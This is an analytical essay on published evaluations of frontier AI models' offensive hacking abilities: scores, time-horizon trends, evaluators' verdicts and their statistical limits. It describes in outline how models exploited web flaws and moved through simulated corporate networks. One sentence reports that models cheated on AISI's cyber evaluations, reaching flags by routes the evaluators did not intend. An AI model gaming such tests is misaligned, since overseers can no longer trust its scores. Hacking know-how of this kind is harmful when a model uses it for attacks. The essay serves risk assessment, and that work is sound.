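Anthropic and Irregular agree that Opus 4 solved 31 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. They don't agree on the total:

| | Challenges | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's report | 48 | 65% | 52% |
| Sum of Anthropic's categories | 58 | 53% | 43% |

Irregular refers readers to Anthropic's card for the detailed results, but the categories there add up to 58 challenges. A later correction to the card can't explain the difference, because the first edition, from May, has the same scores and challenge counts for each category. None of the changes Anthropic has since listed concerns the hacking scores.

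Neither document explains why ten challenges are missing. Irregular's figure for Opus 4 on web challenges is 80%, which matches Anthropic's 12 of 15, so the missing ones are probably in other categories.

The number of solved challenges and Opus 4's lead are the same either way. But the model sounds more capable at 65% than at 53%, which suggests it fails almost half the time. The lower figures are easier to check, because anyone can add up the categories. Irregular doesn't list its 48 challenges or give a total for each category.

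Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.5 has a similar problem within a single document. The text lists 15, 22, 9, 8 and 4 challenges in the five categories, the same as for Claude 4, but the chart captions list 13, 18, 7, 6 and 6, a total of 50. Anthropic also repeats, word for word, the May card's statement that a Claude model had solved a network challenge unaided for the first time, although Opus 4 had already solved two. At least some of the text seems to be left over from the earlier card, so any percentage that depends on it may be unreliable.

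### What changed after Sonnet 3.7

The system cards make it hard to tell how much better Opus 4 was than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 3.7 solved 13 of 23 easy and 4 of 13 medium challenges, but these came from a different set, and the count included the harness-assisted networks. The human times used to define the difficulty labels also changed. An easy challenge took a person less than three hours in the Sonnet 3.7 card and less than 1.5 hours in the Claude 4 card, though the range of SOLVE scores was the same.

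Irregular's report is more useful here because it compares the models on the same tasks. On the website with the guessable session cookie, Sonnet 3.7 almost never succeeded. It tended to fixate on the last file it had read and then try attacks unrelated to the flaw. Sonnet 4 kept track of the whole application, but it worked through a generic list of website vulnerabilities and only sometimes got to the cookie. Opus 4 found the flaw by analysing the source code. Irregular says the model formed hypotheses about possible weaknesses, tested them in turn, and moved on when one proved unproductive.

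In another web challenge, the model had to find a flaw that exposed files on the server, use it to leak the secret into a PDF, and then extract the flag from the PDF. Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in less than 1% of attempts. It sometimes found the flaw but couldn't connect the steps. Sonnet 4 usually found the flaw but rarely completed the remaining steps. Opus 4 completed every step in well over half of its attempts and, without being told to, downloaded a suitable program to read the PDF.

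Pass@30 can hide how reliably a model succeeds, because Sonnet 4's rare successes could count as much as Opus 4's regular ones. The two models may therefore differ greatly in reliability despite their one-challenge gap on web applications and their tie on Cybench.

Irregular gives a third example, from a network challenge. Opus 4 had control of one machine, and an administrator of the whole network had just connected to it. The standard approach is to extract the administrator's credentials from the machine's memory. Opus 4 instead noticed that the administrator had programs running on the machine and took over the access rights of one of them. Irregular compares this to how human penetration testers adapt to the situation they find.

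Part of the improvement came from following instructions better. Irregular told all the models to run several reconnaissance commands per turn. Sonnet 3.7 usually ran only two or three simple ones, so it began with much less information about its target. Opus 4 followed the instruction, which saved turns and made it more likely to finish. Following the instruction helps in a test with a limited context window, but it has little to do with knowledge of hacking.

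The evidence for these findings is thinner than the report's confident tone suggests. Irregular presents its observations as a systematic analysis, but it gives Opus 4's success rate only for the web challenge with the PDF. It doesn't say how it picked its examples or how typical they are. The examples show that Opus 4 could do things Sonnet 3.7 practically never did, but they can't show how often Opus 4 did them.

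### What still went wrong

Irregular found that both Claude 4 models had trouble sticking to a long plan without extensive scaffolding, and that minor setbacks could derail an attack. In one run, Sonnet 4 tried to save a script in a folder that didn't exist. It identified the error and created the folder, but then dropped the plan and tried something completely different instead of saving the script.

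In another run, Sonnet 4 was looking for a server on the local network and scanned only the addresses ending in 1–50 and 200–254. It skipped the 149 in between, more than half of the range. A human tester would probably notice and fix this bug in a minute, but a model that doesn't notice it may conclude that the server isn't there.

The models also struggled to turn knowledge into working attacks. In challenges that required analysing a computer's memory, they consistently chose appropriate tools but used the wrong settings or misread the output. When a tool returned something unexpected, they often failed to adapt.

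These problems resemble the ones Irregular saw in o3. As with o3, better software around the model might catch some of them, and Irregular expected improvements in planning and execution to bring significant further gains.

Irregular attributes the weaknesses to both models, but the two failures it describes in detail are Sonnet 4's, while the most impressive successes are Opus 4's. Readers therefore see much less of how Opus 4, the stronger model, failed, and those failures matter most for judging the risk.

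### The later Claude 4 models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 with a shorter set of tests. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) contains no new results from outside hacking tests. Anthropic considered the model an incremental update and didn't ask its government partners to run new tests before release. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 Cybench challenges, compared with 16 for Opus 4.

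That improvement of two challenges is too small to mean much, because Opus 4's own results differed by at least one challenge between tests. In May, it solved 22 Cybench challenges. The addendum used 35 of the full 40, leaving out five, so with the same results Opus 4 would have solved at least 17. It solved 16, so it failed at least one challenge it had solved in May, either by chance or because the setup had changed.

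Progress was much clearer with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Anthropic tested it on 23 challenges developed with Irregular and this time reported the average success rate for a single attempt. The model did better than its predecessors in almost every category, with most of the gains on medium and hard challenges, but it solved almost nothing at the expert level. No Claude model in the comparison, including Sonnet 4.5, obtained any of the critical data in five simulated networks.

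Irregular's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation* concludes that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker, the same conclusion Irregular had reached about o3. Like GPT-5, the model sometimes identified several possible solutions, including correct ones, but never tried them. This happened because it had low confidence in them or had too many options to choose from.

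Cybench is the only test that appears in the cards for all these models, though Anthropic never used quite the same version of it for long:

| Model | Challenges run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | 34 | 15 solved at least once |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May | 39 | 22 each, 30 attempts |
| Opus 4, August | 35 | 16, 30 attempts |
| Opus 4.1 | 35 | 18, 30 attempts |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 37 | over 80%, 30 attempts |
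| Opus 4.5 | a subset of the 40 | 82% on average, one attempt |

The improvement after Opus 4.1 is too large for differences in the selection of challenges to explain. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 did better with one attempt per challenge than Opus 4.1 did with ten. By November, Opus 4.5 succeeded more often with one attempt than Opus 4 had with 30 attempts six months earlier.

According to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Opus 4.5 before its release, and hacking was among the subjects they covered. The card reports some of their work in other areas but, as with the two governments' tests of Opus 4 in May, not their findings on hacking.

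## What the UK AI Security Institute measured, and how fast results aged

AISI's publications provide some of the information that Anthropic's system cards leave out. AISI's trends report covers models released from 2022 to October 2025, and the institute has continued some of the same measurements into 2026, so its results also show how quickly an assessment of one model goes out of date. The report doesn't name individual models, though, so readers can't tell which figures belong to o3, GPT-5 or Claude 4.

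### Narrow tasks at four levels of skill

Most of AISI's hacking results come from a suite of self-contained tasks, mainly CTFs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI paper, used 71 of them, in areas such as web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering. AISI sorts its tasks into four levels according to the experience a person would need:

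- **Technical non-expert:** some technical training but little or no knowledge of security, like a data analyst.
- **Apprentice:** one to three years of professional experience. AISI puts less-skilled hackers for hire and opportunistic criminals here.
- **Practitioner:** three to ten years, or a specialism such as writing ransomware.
- **Expert:** at least ten years and deep knowledge of several fields.

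These labels describe tasks, so a model that solves apprentice-level tasks can't necessarily do an apprentice's job. In a CTF, somebody has already planted a flaw and set a clear goal. The boundaries are also slightly inconsistent, as AISI defines an apprentice as having one to three years of experience in its glossary but less than one year in its list of milestones.

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of attempts at apprentice-level tasks. Two years later, they completed 50% on average. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task, which is a low threshold.

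AISI's April 2026 post *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* dates this more precisely, reporting that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. OpenAI released o3 that month, so o3 may well have been the first to do so, but AISI doesn't name the model in either place.

McFadyen and colleagues analysed AISI's runs of ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. They count a task as "unlocked" if at least two of the five attempts succeed, so a single lucky run doesn't count. All ten models unlocked the same 27 of the 71 tasks. o3 and GPT-5 therefore each unlocked at least 38% of the tasks, and probably more. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 weren't among the ten.

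### The range with nine flags

AISI's trends report also describes a cyber range with nine flags that together make up one multi-step attack. Each flag takes a sequence of actions to reach. AISI published results for only the first three. Models reached the easiest of these increasingly often, but success rates on the other two remained low.

AISI presents this as evidence that models struggled with attacks that require success at several stages. The test supports a slightly different conclusion, because AISI ran each flag in isolation and a model that failed at one still got a clean try at the next. Earlier mistakes therefore can't explain the low scores on the second and third flags, so the models must have found those stages hard in themselves. The test didn't measure how well models could chain all nine flags, though they would presumably have done worse.

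### From success rates to time horizons

Success rates depend on how hard the tasks are, so they're difficult to compare across suites or over long periods. AISI therefore also reports time horizons, using a method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task would take a human expert.

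The method has three steps. AISI first assigns each task a human completion time. It then runs a model on all the tasks and records how often it succeeds. Finally it fits a curve through the results, with the probability of success falling as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. A simple curve of this type is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon and b determines how steeply success falls off around it.

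AISI puts the 50% horizon of the best models at less than ten minutes in early 2023 and over an hour by mid-2025. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This lower figure doesn't show that the newer model was worse, because a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. If a single model had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, b, the steepness of its success curve, would be about 1.05. That model would succeed at about 93% of five-minute tasks, half of the hour-long ones and about 19% of those that take a person four hours.

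(This is an illustration that combines two separate results. AISI hasn't published such a curve for any model from 2025.)

The 50% figure is more relevant if an attacker can check the result and easily try again. If an agent has to work through a long attack unattended, a 50% chance of success on each hour of work is poor, so the 80% figure is a better guide to what it can do reliably.

Both figures are quite uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Some tasks that people finish quickly are hard for models, and vice versa. AISI also used a simple scaffold and limited the Sonnet 4.5 runs to 2.5 million tokens per task, which makes results comparable over time but lowers them. The 16-minute figure therefore strictly applies only to tasks like those in AISI's suite, run with that setup and token limit.

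### The Last Ones

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", tests the ability to chain attack steps together, which the isolated flags don't. The attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database on a simulated corporate network. This requires scouting the network, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving from machine to machine and working out how a piece of software functions. McFadyen and colleagues group the range's 32 steps into nine milestones. These match the nine flags of the range in the trends report, so the two ranges may be the same network, though AISI doesn't say so. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

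The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in some ways. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network, no defenders respond, and there is no penalty for actions that would normally set off alarms.

AISI tested four models from 2025 on this attack: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex. The published comparison doesn't include o3, GPT-5, Opus 4 or Sonnet 4. AISI plots the average number of steps each model completed, but gives the figure in its text only for the best two, both from 2026. The second-best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, or half the attack, so no model from 2025 averaged more than that.

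The Sonnet 4.5 result is the most useful for judging that year's models. The model's progress flattened out within the tested budget of 100 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues conclude that it "appears to hit a capability floor". It seems to have got stuck because it couldn't do the next steps, and more tokens with the same scaffold wouldn't have got it much further. Sonnet 4.5 was newer than Opus 4 and did better in Anthropic's own tests, so Opus 4 would probably have got stuck as well.

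Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the range. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The three complete runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each, more than Opus 4.6's average.

By May 2026 AISI had tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. A second range, "Cooling Tower", gives better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger than the first. It covers operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. The first checkpoint never completed it, and the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

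AISI concluded from the first Mythos Preview results that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but that the tests couldn't show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

### Projecting a 2025 result forward

In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every eight months, at both the 50% and 80% levels. In February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models came out (models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering).

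Some of the revision probably comes from the choice of period. In its trends report, AISI gives the eight-month figure for growth since early 2023 and calls it an estimated upper bound. If progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, a trend fitted to the whole period averages slower and faster growth. In that case, the eight-month figure already understated the pace of progress in 2025 when AISI published it in December.

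The projection is simple. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

h₀ × 2^(m/d).

Starting from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, a year of growth gives

16 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 45 minutes, or 16 × 2^(12/4.7) ≈ 94 minutes.

The 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model. When AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn, the results ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, which would put the horizon after a year between 84 and 122 minutes.

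The gap between the two estimates grows quickly over longer periods. A task that takes an expert four hours, roughly the top of the medium band in Anthropic's difficulty scale, is 3.9 doublings from 16 minutes. If task length doubles every eight months, models would reliably handle such tasks in about 31 months, by spring 2028. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they would do so in about 18 months, by spring 2027. A security team that planned around the trends report would have expected about a year more to prepare than the faster estimate gives.

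AISI warns that its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and the next results, for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in mid-2026, about nine months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, puts the 80% horizon at the frontier at roughly two hours with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens. For that point, the slower trend gives 35 minutes and the faster one 60. With a budget of 50 million tokens, the estimate is 14 hours, already past the four-hour mark.

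The two-hour figure is rough because AISI had too few long tasks. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the small budget, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them. With so few failures, there is little evidence of where either model's limit is. AISI said in May that it couldn't tell whether the two models' results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

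Some scores may also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that gets a flag by a route the evaluators didn't intend may be less skilled than its score suggests.

AISI calculates that METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. METR is a separate organisation and used different tasks, so its results make it unlikely that the fast growth is just a quirk of AISI's suite.

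McFadyen and colleagues also measure the change over a single year by fitting a trend across the ten models they analysed. On this trend, the chance that a model unlocks a task of average difficulty rose by about 49 percentage points from o3 in April 2025 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, with the biggest gains on harder tasks. Newer models also used fewer output tokens. On the 27 tasks that all ten models unlocked, the newest needed only about 40% as many as the oldest.

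### Three signs that the 2025 verdicts had expired

Irregular noticed a change before AISI revised its estimate. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, which uses data up to November 2025, describes a "capability shift". The best available models scored near zero on the firm's private hard challenges until mid-2025, but by late autumn they succeeded about 60% of the time. Public Cybench scores rose similarly, from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most models below 25% until the end of 2024. By March 2026, AISI was citing Irregular's finding alongside its own results in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

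Irregular's 60% is an average across the strongest models of the time. The tasks stayed the same, but the scaffolds changed along with the models, and Irregular attributes part of the rise to better scaffolding and tools. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Irregular's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published that November, in which the model solved none of six hard challenges. Perhaps the two sets of hard challenges differed, or other models and better scaffolds produced most of the rise. Irregular doesn't break the average down by model, so there's no way to check.

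The second sign is OpenAI's decision in February 2026 to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber capability, the first of its models to get that classification. This looks like a clear line between safe and dangerous models, but Irregular's scores don't show one:

| Irregular's average success rate | GPT-5.2 (below High) | GPT-5.3-Codex (High) |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 73% | 53% |
| Network | 100% | 86% |
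| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 83% | 72% |

GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower than GPT-5.2 in every category, although OpenAI rated it as more dangerous. That probably isn't a real decline, because Irregular ran GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own command-line tool and describes using its own agent for GPT-5.2. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* calls the models "materially similar" and reports that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't complete any scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks. The model often found a plausible way in, then lost track of the attack over several stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption turned out to be wrong.

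Irregular regards the High rating as a conservative choice that early-warning thresholds may trigger. If that's right, the timing of the rating reflects OpenAI's caution more than a jump in skill between December and February. It also makes GPT-5.2's rating harder to explain. OpenAI had placed that model below High only two months before it gave a High rating to a model that Irregular could barely distinguish from it.

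The completion of "The Last Ones" in April 2026 is better evidence than either of the other two. It doesn't depend on an average over unnamed models or on a company's judgement. A larger budget doesn't explain it either, because Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex each had five runs with the same limit of 100 million tokens and never finished. (Sonnet 3.7 had only 10 million.) The gaps between the releases of 2025 and these events were short:

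| Event | Months after o3 | After Claude 4 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks at about 60% (November 2025) | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| First High rating in cyber (February 2026) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| First completed AISI range (April 2026) | 12 | 11 | 8 |

The tests aged too. RAND, an American research organisation, reports in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) may be close to saturation, the point at which models solve nearly all of them and scores no longer distinguish one model from another. RAND notes that AISI's results suggest the same for cyber ranges without defenders. AISI is therefore building ranges with active defences.

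### Wrong, or soon overtaken

None of these events shows that the evaluators misjudged o3, Claude 4 or GPT-5. Irregular concluded in April 2025 that o3 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. Mythos Preview's success a year later is compatible with that conclusion, which was only about o3. Showing that Irregular was wrong at the time would require evidence that o3 itself could do more than the tests suggested.

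AISI's data contains a little evidence of this kind, and it is mixed. On the narrow tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, including o3 and GPT-5, were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Tests with much smaller token budgets would therefore have understated what these models could do on puzzles. On the long attack, Sonnet 4.5 stalled well before its tokens ran out. That supports the 2025 verdicts on what mattered most for catastrophic risk, since a model that can't get through an undefended network with 100 million tokens isn't close to running a major operation alone. But AISI used a simple scaffold, and a more elaborate one might have got the model further.

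The evaluators didn't claim that their results would last, either. OpenAI wrote in the o3 system card that it expected future models to do better on its ranges. Irregular wrote in its account of the capability shift that it was "cautious about treating these limitations as stable security assumptions". An assessment of one model doesn't show what attackers can get from AI in general, because an attacker in mid-2026 has no reason to keep using o3.

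An assessment of a model can also become outdated without a new release, if someone builds a better scaffold for it or the developer updates it. The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview had the same name, but only the newer one completed "Cooling Tower".

Open-weight models also shorten the time a verdict stays useful, because anyone can download one and run it without the developer's monitoring. In July 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A company that rates a model High and adds safeguards can control access to that model, but if the gap stays this small, attackers will be able to get similar ability from open-weight models within about half a year.

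## The argument from test failures to low risk

None of the evaluators or developers of o3, GPT-5 and Claude 4 claimed that these models give attackers no meaningful help, though their published verdicts are easy to read that way. Their claims are narrower, and some are much stronger than others.

### What the evaluators concluded

For o3, OpenAI reported Irregular's conclusion in its system card, and Irregular published its own version a day later. There are also two versions of the conclusion for GPT-5, one in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and one from Irregular. For Claude 4, the only overall verdict comes from Anthropic, because Irregular's report covers the models' strengths and weaknesses but includes no judgment of the risk.

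| Model | Published in | Wording | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | system card | "only limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator" | it helps beginners a lot |
| o3 and o4-mini | evaluator's own page | "do not pose a significant risk as a cyber-offensive tool" | they pose a small risk |
| GPT-5 | system card | "limited assistance to a moderately skilled cyberoffensive operator" | it helps beginners a lot |
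| GPT-5 | evaluator's own page | "falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool" | it helps anyone who can keep retrying |
| Claude 4 | system card | "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain" | they help ordinary criminals a lot |

The statement on Irregular's page about o3 is the broadest, since it covers attackers at every skill level. The system card's version covers only moderately skilled people. These people can do most easy challenges themselves, so a model that solves those mainly saves them time, while a beginner might gain more. Irregular based both statements on the same tests and didn't explain the difference.

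Irregular's statement about GPT-5 is the weakest of the five, because a tool doesn't have to be dependable to be useful. Irregular made this point itself in December 2025, when it warned that a low success rate "may seem reassuring" even if repeated attempts make the attack worth the money.

The GPT-5 card also states, in a sentence modelled on OpenAI's definition of High capability, that GPT-5 doesn't automate operations against reasonably hardened targets or "enable" the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The definition uses "automating" where the card uses "enable", which matters because a model can enable a person to do something without automating it. This is the closest any of these documents comes to denying meaningful uplift, and it covers only work on vulnerabilities. The card describes no hacking test with human participants that could support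 it.

OpenAI made its broadest claim in the Preparedness Framework, which it published the day before the o3 card. It wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like cybersecurity. But the framework counts only the very largest harms as severe, so a model could help many criminals without contradicting that claim.

Anthropic's card even gives a reason to think Claude 4 might provide uplift. Opus 4 solved 12 of the 15 web application challenges, and Anthropic thinks even moderate success rates in this area could meaningfully help, for instance, beginners who can't understand a vulnerability scanner's output.

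### The steps of the argument

Neither Irregular nor the developers wrote out their reasoning in full. It seems to go roughly like this:

1. Serious attacks require certain skills, such as exploiting difficult vulnerabilities and carrying a long plan through a network.
2. A model with those skills would solve hard challenges.
3. The evaluators brought out everything the model could do.
4. The model failed the hard challenges.
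5. So the model lacks the skills, and it adds little to what attackers can do already.

The first half of the conclusion, that the model lacks the skills, follows from the premises that a model with the skills would have solved the challenges and that this one didn't.

The second half needs an extra assumption, that the hard parts of an attack hold attackers back. Anthropic assumes something similar about binary exploitation, arguing that models without this skill are unlikely to run operations alone or to meaningfully help experts. The assumption is plausible for experts, who don't need help with the easy parts, but less so for beginners. Anthropic's own ASL-3 scenarios include a large increase in crude attacks by unsophisticated people.

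### The case for the verdicts

Real attacks are harder than these tests. Anthropic notes that real systems run more complex software, receive updates quickly and resist repeated attempts to break in. In April 2025, no OpenAI model could get through even a two-machine practice network without being given part of the solution. A model that needs such help is very unlikely to cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage by itself.

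OpenAI and Irregular also reached compatible conclusions using different challenges, each finding that o3 couldn't do the most demanding ones. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the evaluators for the different models had been unconnected, but Irregular worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a blind spot in its methods could affect the results for all these models. The government institutes' findings on hacking might have resolved this doubt, but neither company's system card reports them.

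A failure is also more informative if the evaluators know why it happened. A score of zero might mean that a server crashed or the model refused the task. Irregular examined the runs and found that the models themselves had made mistakes, such as ignoring a useful discovery.

METR gave a fuller account of GPT-5's failures, on software tasks. In OpenAI's GPT-5 card, METR identifies at least seven tasks that the model never completed and where METR is confident that the failures reflect real limits. Irregular published no such count for its hard challenges. The card's only detailed case study of a hacking run covers a success on a four-machine network challenge that o3 had failed. GPT-5 first attacked the target directly and failed. It then explored a file server, worked out from the logs how the target communicated, and used this to get the flag.

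Finally, most of the claims are modest. Showing that a model gives limited help to one type of attacker takes much less evidence than showing that it helps nobody. OpenAI also called its o3 results a lower bound, and Anthropic expected future models to improve further.

### Where the critics disagree

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, written in June after the releases of o3 and Claude 4, Stein-Perlman (2025) argues that companies usually don't explain why their models' test results, which often look strong, indicate safety. He considers this a particular problem for biology and hacking. He also argues that the companies don't bring out their models' full ability and share too little for outsiders to tell how large the shortfall is.

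These complaints affect different steps of the argument. One step assumes that the hard parts hold attackers back. Anthropic reports that it banned a user with limited coding abilities who was using Claude to develop malware. In *Building AI for cyber defenders* (October 2025), the company wrote that research and experience had shown that frontier AI is useful to attackers. The ban doesn't show how much the model contributed, but the user is the kind of attacker that the "moderately skilled" verdicts leave out. The dispute over this step is whether test results predict real-world harm.

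Irregular describes hacking-competition challenges as "often unrealistic", so hard challenges may also be a poor measure of skill. Unrealistic challenges can make a model seem either more or less dangerous than it is. A model may pass a challenge that leaves out defenders and still be useless in a real attack. The case for safety is weakened only by the opposite error, where a dangerous model fails because the challenge demands an obscure trick that real attackers never need.

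Critics and defenders also disagree about elicitation. Irregular gave GPT-5 50 turns per challenge and used techniques meant to maximise its performance. XBOW got much better performance from the same model by using a team of specialised agents.

OpenAI's own results raise a similar doubt. A smaller reasoning model released with GPT-5, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did better on the ranges than the full-size one. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the larger model's runs were typically shorter. If so, some of GPT-5's failures may be due more to its short runs than to a lack of ability.

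METR dealt with this uncertainty by listing the assumptions behind its conclusions about GPT-5. One was that OpenAI knew of no elicitation technique that would drastically improve performance, and OpenAI assured METR that this was true. The card contains no such list for Irregular's hacking verdict. According to OpenAI's o3 card, METR had also cautioned that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a fully trained model.

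The simplest objection is that models don't always fail the hard challenges. Although o3 did, Opus 4 solved three of its 14 and Sonnet 4 solved two. Anthropic therefore needed a different argument for Claude 4, about how much success is still compatible with low risk.

The remaining dispute is about what outsiders can check. Irregular keeps its hard challenges and its records of the failed runs private, so readers can't tell whether a challenge was fair or a failure was genuine. In a comment under his post, Stein-Perlman wondered whether tests for dangerous capabilities make much difference at all.

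### How much four failures can show

o3 solved none of Irregular's four hard challenges. Suppose there is a large pool of similar challenges, that o3 could solve a share p of them, and that Irregular's four are a random sample from the pool. The chance that o3 fails all four is then

(1 − p)⁴.

If o3 could solve a quarter of the pool, it would still fail all four about 32% of the time. To find the highest solve rate that the result doesn't exclude at 95% one-sided confidence, set the chance to 5%:

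p = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.53.

So the four failures rule out only solve rates above about 53%. This adds little, because o3 solved 54% of the medium challenges and would presumably do worse on hard ones. Irregular would have needed 29 failures in 29 hard challenges to rule out a solve rate above 10%, and 59 in 59 to rule out one above 5%.

The calculation assumes that Irregular's four challenges were a random sample, which they probably weren't. If all four depended on the same skill, they amount to fewer than four independent tests, but if Irregular chose them to cover very different skills, the failures are more informative than the calculation suggests. The calculation also leaves out what Irregular learned from examining the runs. The score is too weak to support the verdict on o3, which therefore has to rest mostly on that examination and on OpenAI's ranges.

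A thousand attempts at the same four challenges would show precisely how well o3 does on those four, but almost nothing about how it would do on a fifth. OpenAI describes a related limitation of its own confidence intervals, which it calculates by repeatedly resampling the recorded attempts at each problem. This method accounts for chance variation between attempts, but not for all of the variation between problems. OpenAI warns that the intervals can therefore be too narrow, especially when a success rate is near 0% or 100%. If every attempt failed, every resample also contains only failures, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

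Too few attempts can also mislead. ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI model released before GPT-5, failed the two-machine scenario in all 16 of its original runs. When OpenAI later ran the scenario 30 times, the model succeeded once. If its true success rate is one in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all 16 runs.

GPT-5's result on hard challenges also changed with a larger test. In August 2025 it had solved none of four, and Irregular gave this as its reason for concluding that the model would provide limited assistance. In the comparison that OpenAI published in November, which used Irregular's larger suite, GPT-5 had solved one of six. The stated reason for the verdict no longer held, though one success doesn't overturn the verdict itself. One success in six is still compatible with solve rates from about 1% to 58%, with each limit set at 95% one-sided confidence.

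### Results without a pass mark

Anthropic described its binary exploitation challenges as "effective rule-out evaluations". A rule-out evaluation tests a skill that a dangerous model would need, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous. Passing doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, so evaluators then have to look at other evidence.

Opus 4 solved five of the nine challenges. Anthropic didn't state how many a model had to solve to pass, so it's unclear whether Opus 4 failed. Anthropic considered *consistent* success the likely minimum for meaningful help, and five solves don't show consistency, because one success in 30 attempts counted as a solve. But it's also reasonable to argue that a model that solves more than half the challenges clearly has some of the skill. Sonnet 4 is a clearer case, because it solved only three challenges, all of them easy.

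If the test didn't rule out Opus 4, the reassurance has to come from other evidence, most naturally the network challenges, which were Anthropic's key indicators. Anthropic wrote that their realism made "any success significant", and Opus 4 solved two of the four. Anthropic acknowledged the progress but said it was within expectations for a model that had become better at coding and long tasks. It still concluded that the capabilities weren't catastrophically risky, without saying what result would have changed that conclusion.

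The same system card shows that Anthropic could set a threshold in advance. For AI research ability, it had committed to a rule-out threshold of 0.6 on a suite of research tasks. Opus 4 scored 0.355 and Sonnet 4 scored 0.365, both well below it. The result still leaves some doubt. Both models scored lower than the older Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had tuned the prompts for the older model.

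OpenAI's o3 card has the same gap. o3 solved 59% of the professional-level CTF challenges, and OpenAI judged that it hadn't been able to "sufficiently succeed" at them, but the card doesn't say what would have been sufficient. According to the card, OpenAI compares the score with thresholds set by the Preparedness Framework. This suggests that a number may exist, but the framework's definition of High capability doesn't contain one.

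OpenAI explained its April verdict on the ranges more clearly, saying that neither o3 nor o4-mini could solve either scenario without solution code. But by August, gpt-5-thinking-mini had solved the two-machine scenario unaided in two of 30 runs and, with hints, had become the first model to solve the online retailer scenario. OpenAI decided that these results still didn't "meet the bar for establishing significant cyber risk", because the simple scenario required little depth of skill and the model needed considerable help with the others.

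OpenAI had treated the two-machine scenario as an easy test from the start, so its reason for discounting the success wasn't new. But OpenAI didn't define the standard a model had to meet before or after the test, so readers can't tell whether that standard changed.

### Showing danger or ruling it out

The verdicts also depend on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic concluded that the Claude 4 models "do not demonstrate" catastrophic hacking capabilities. For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic asked in the same system card whether it could rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It couldn't, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

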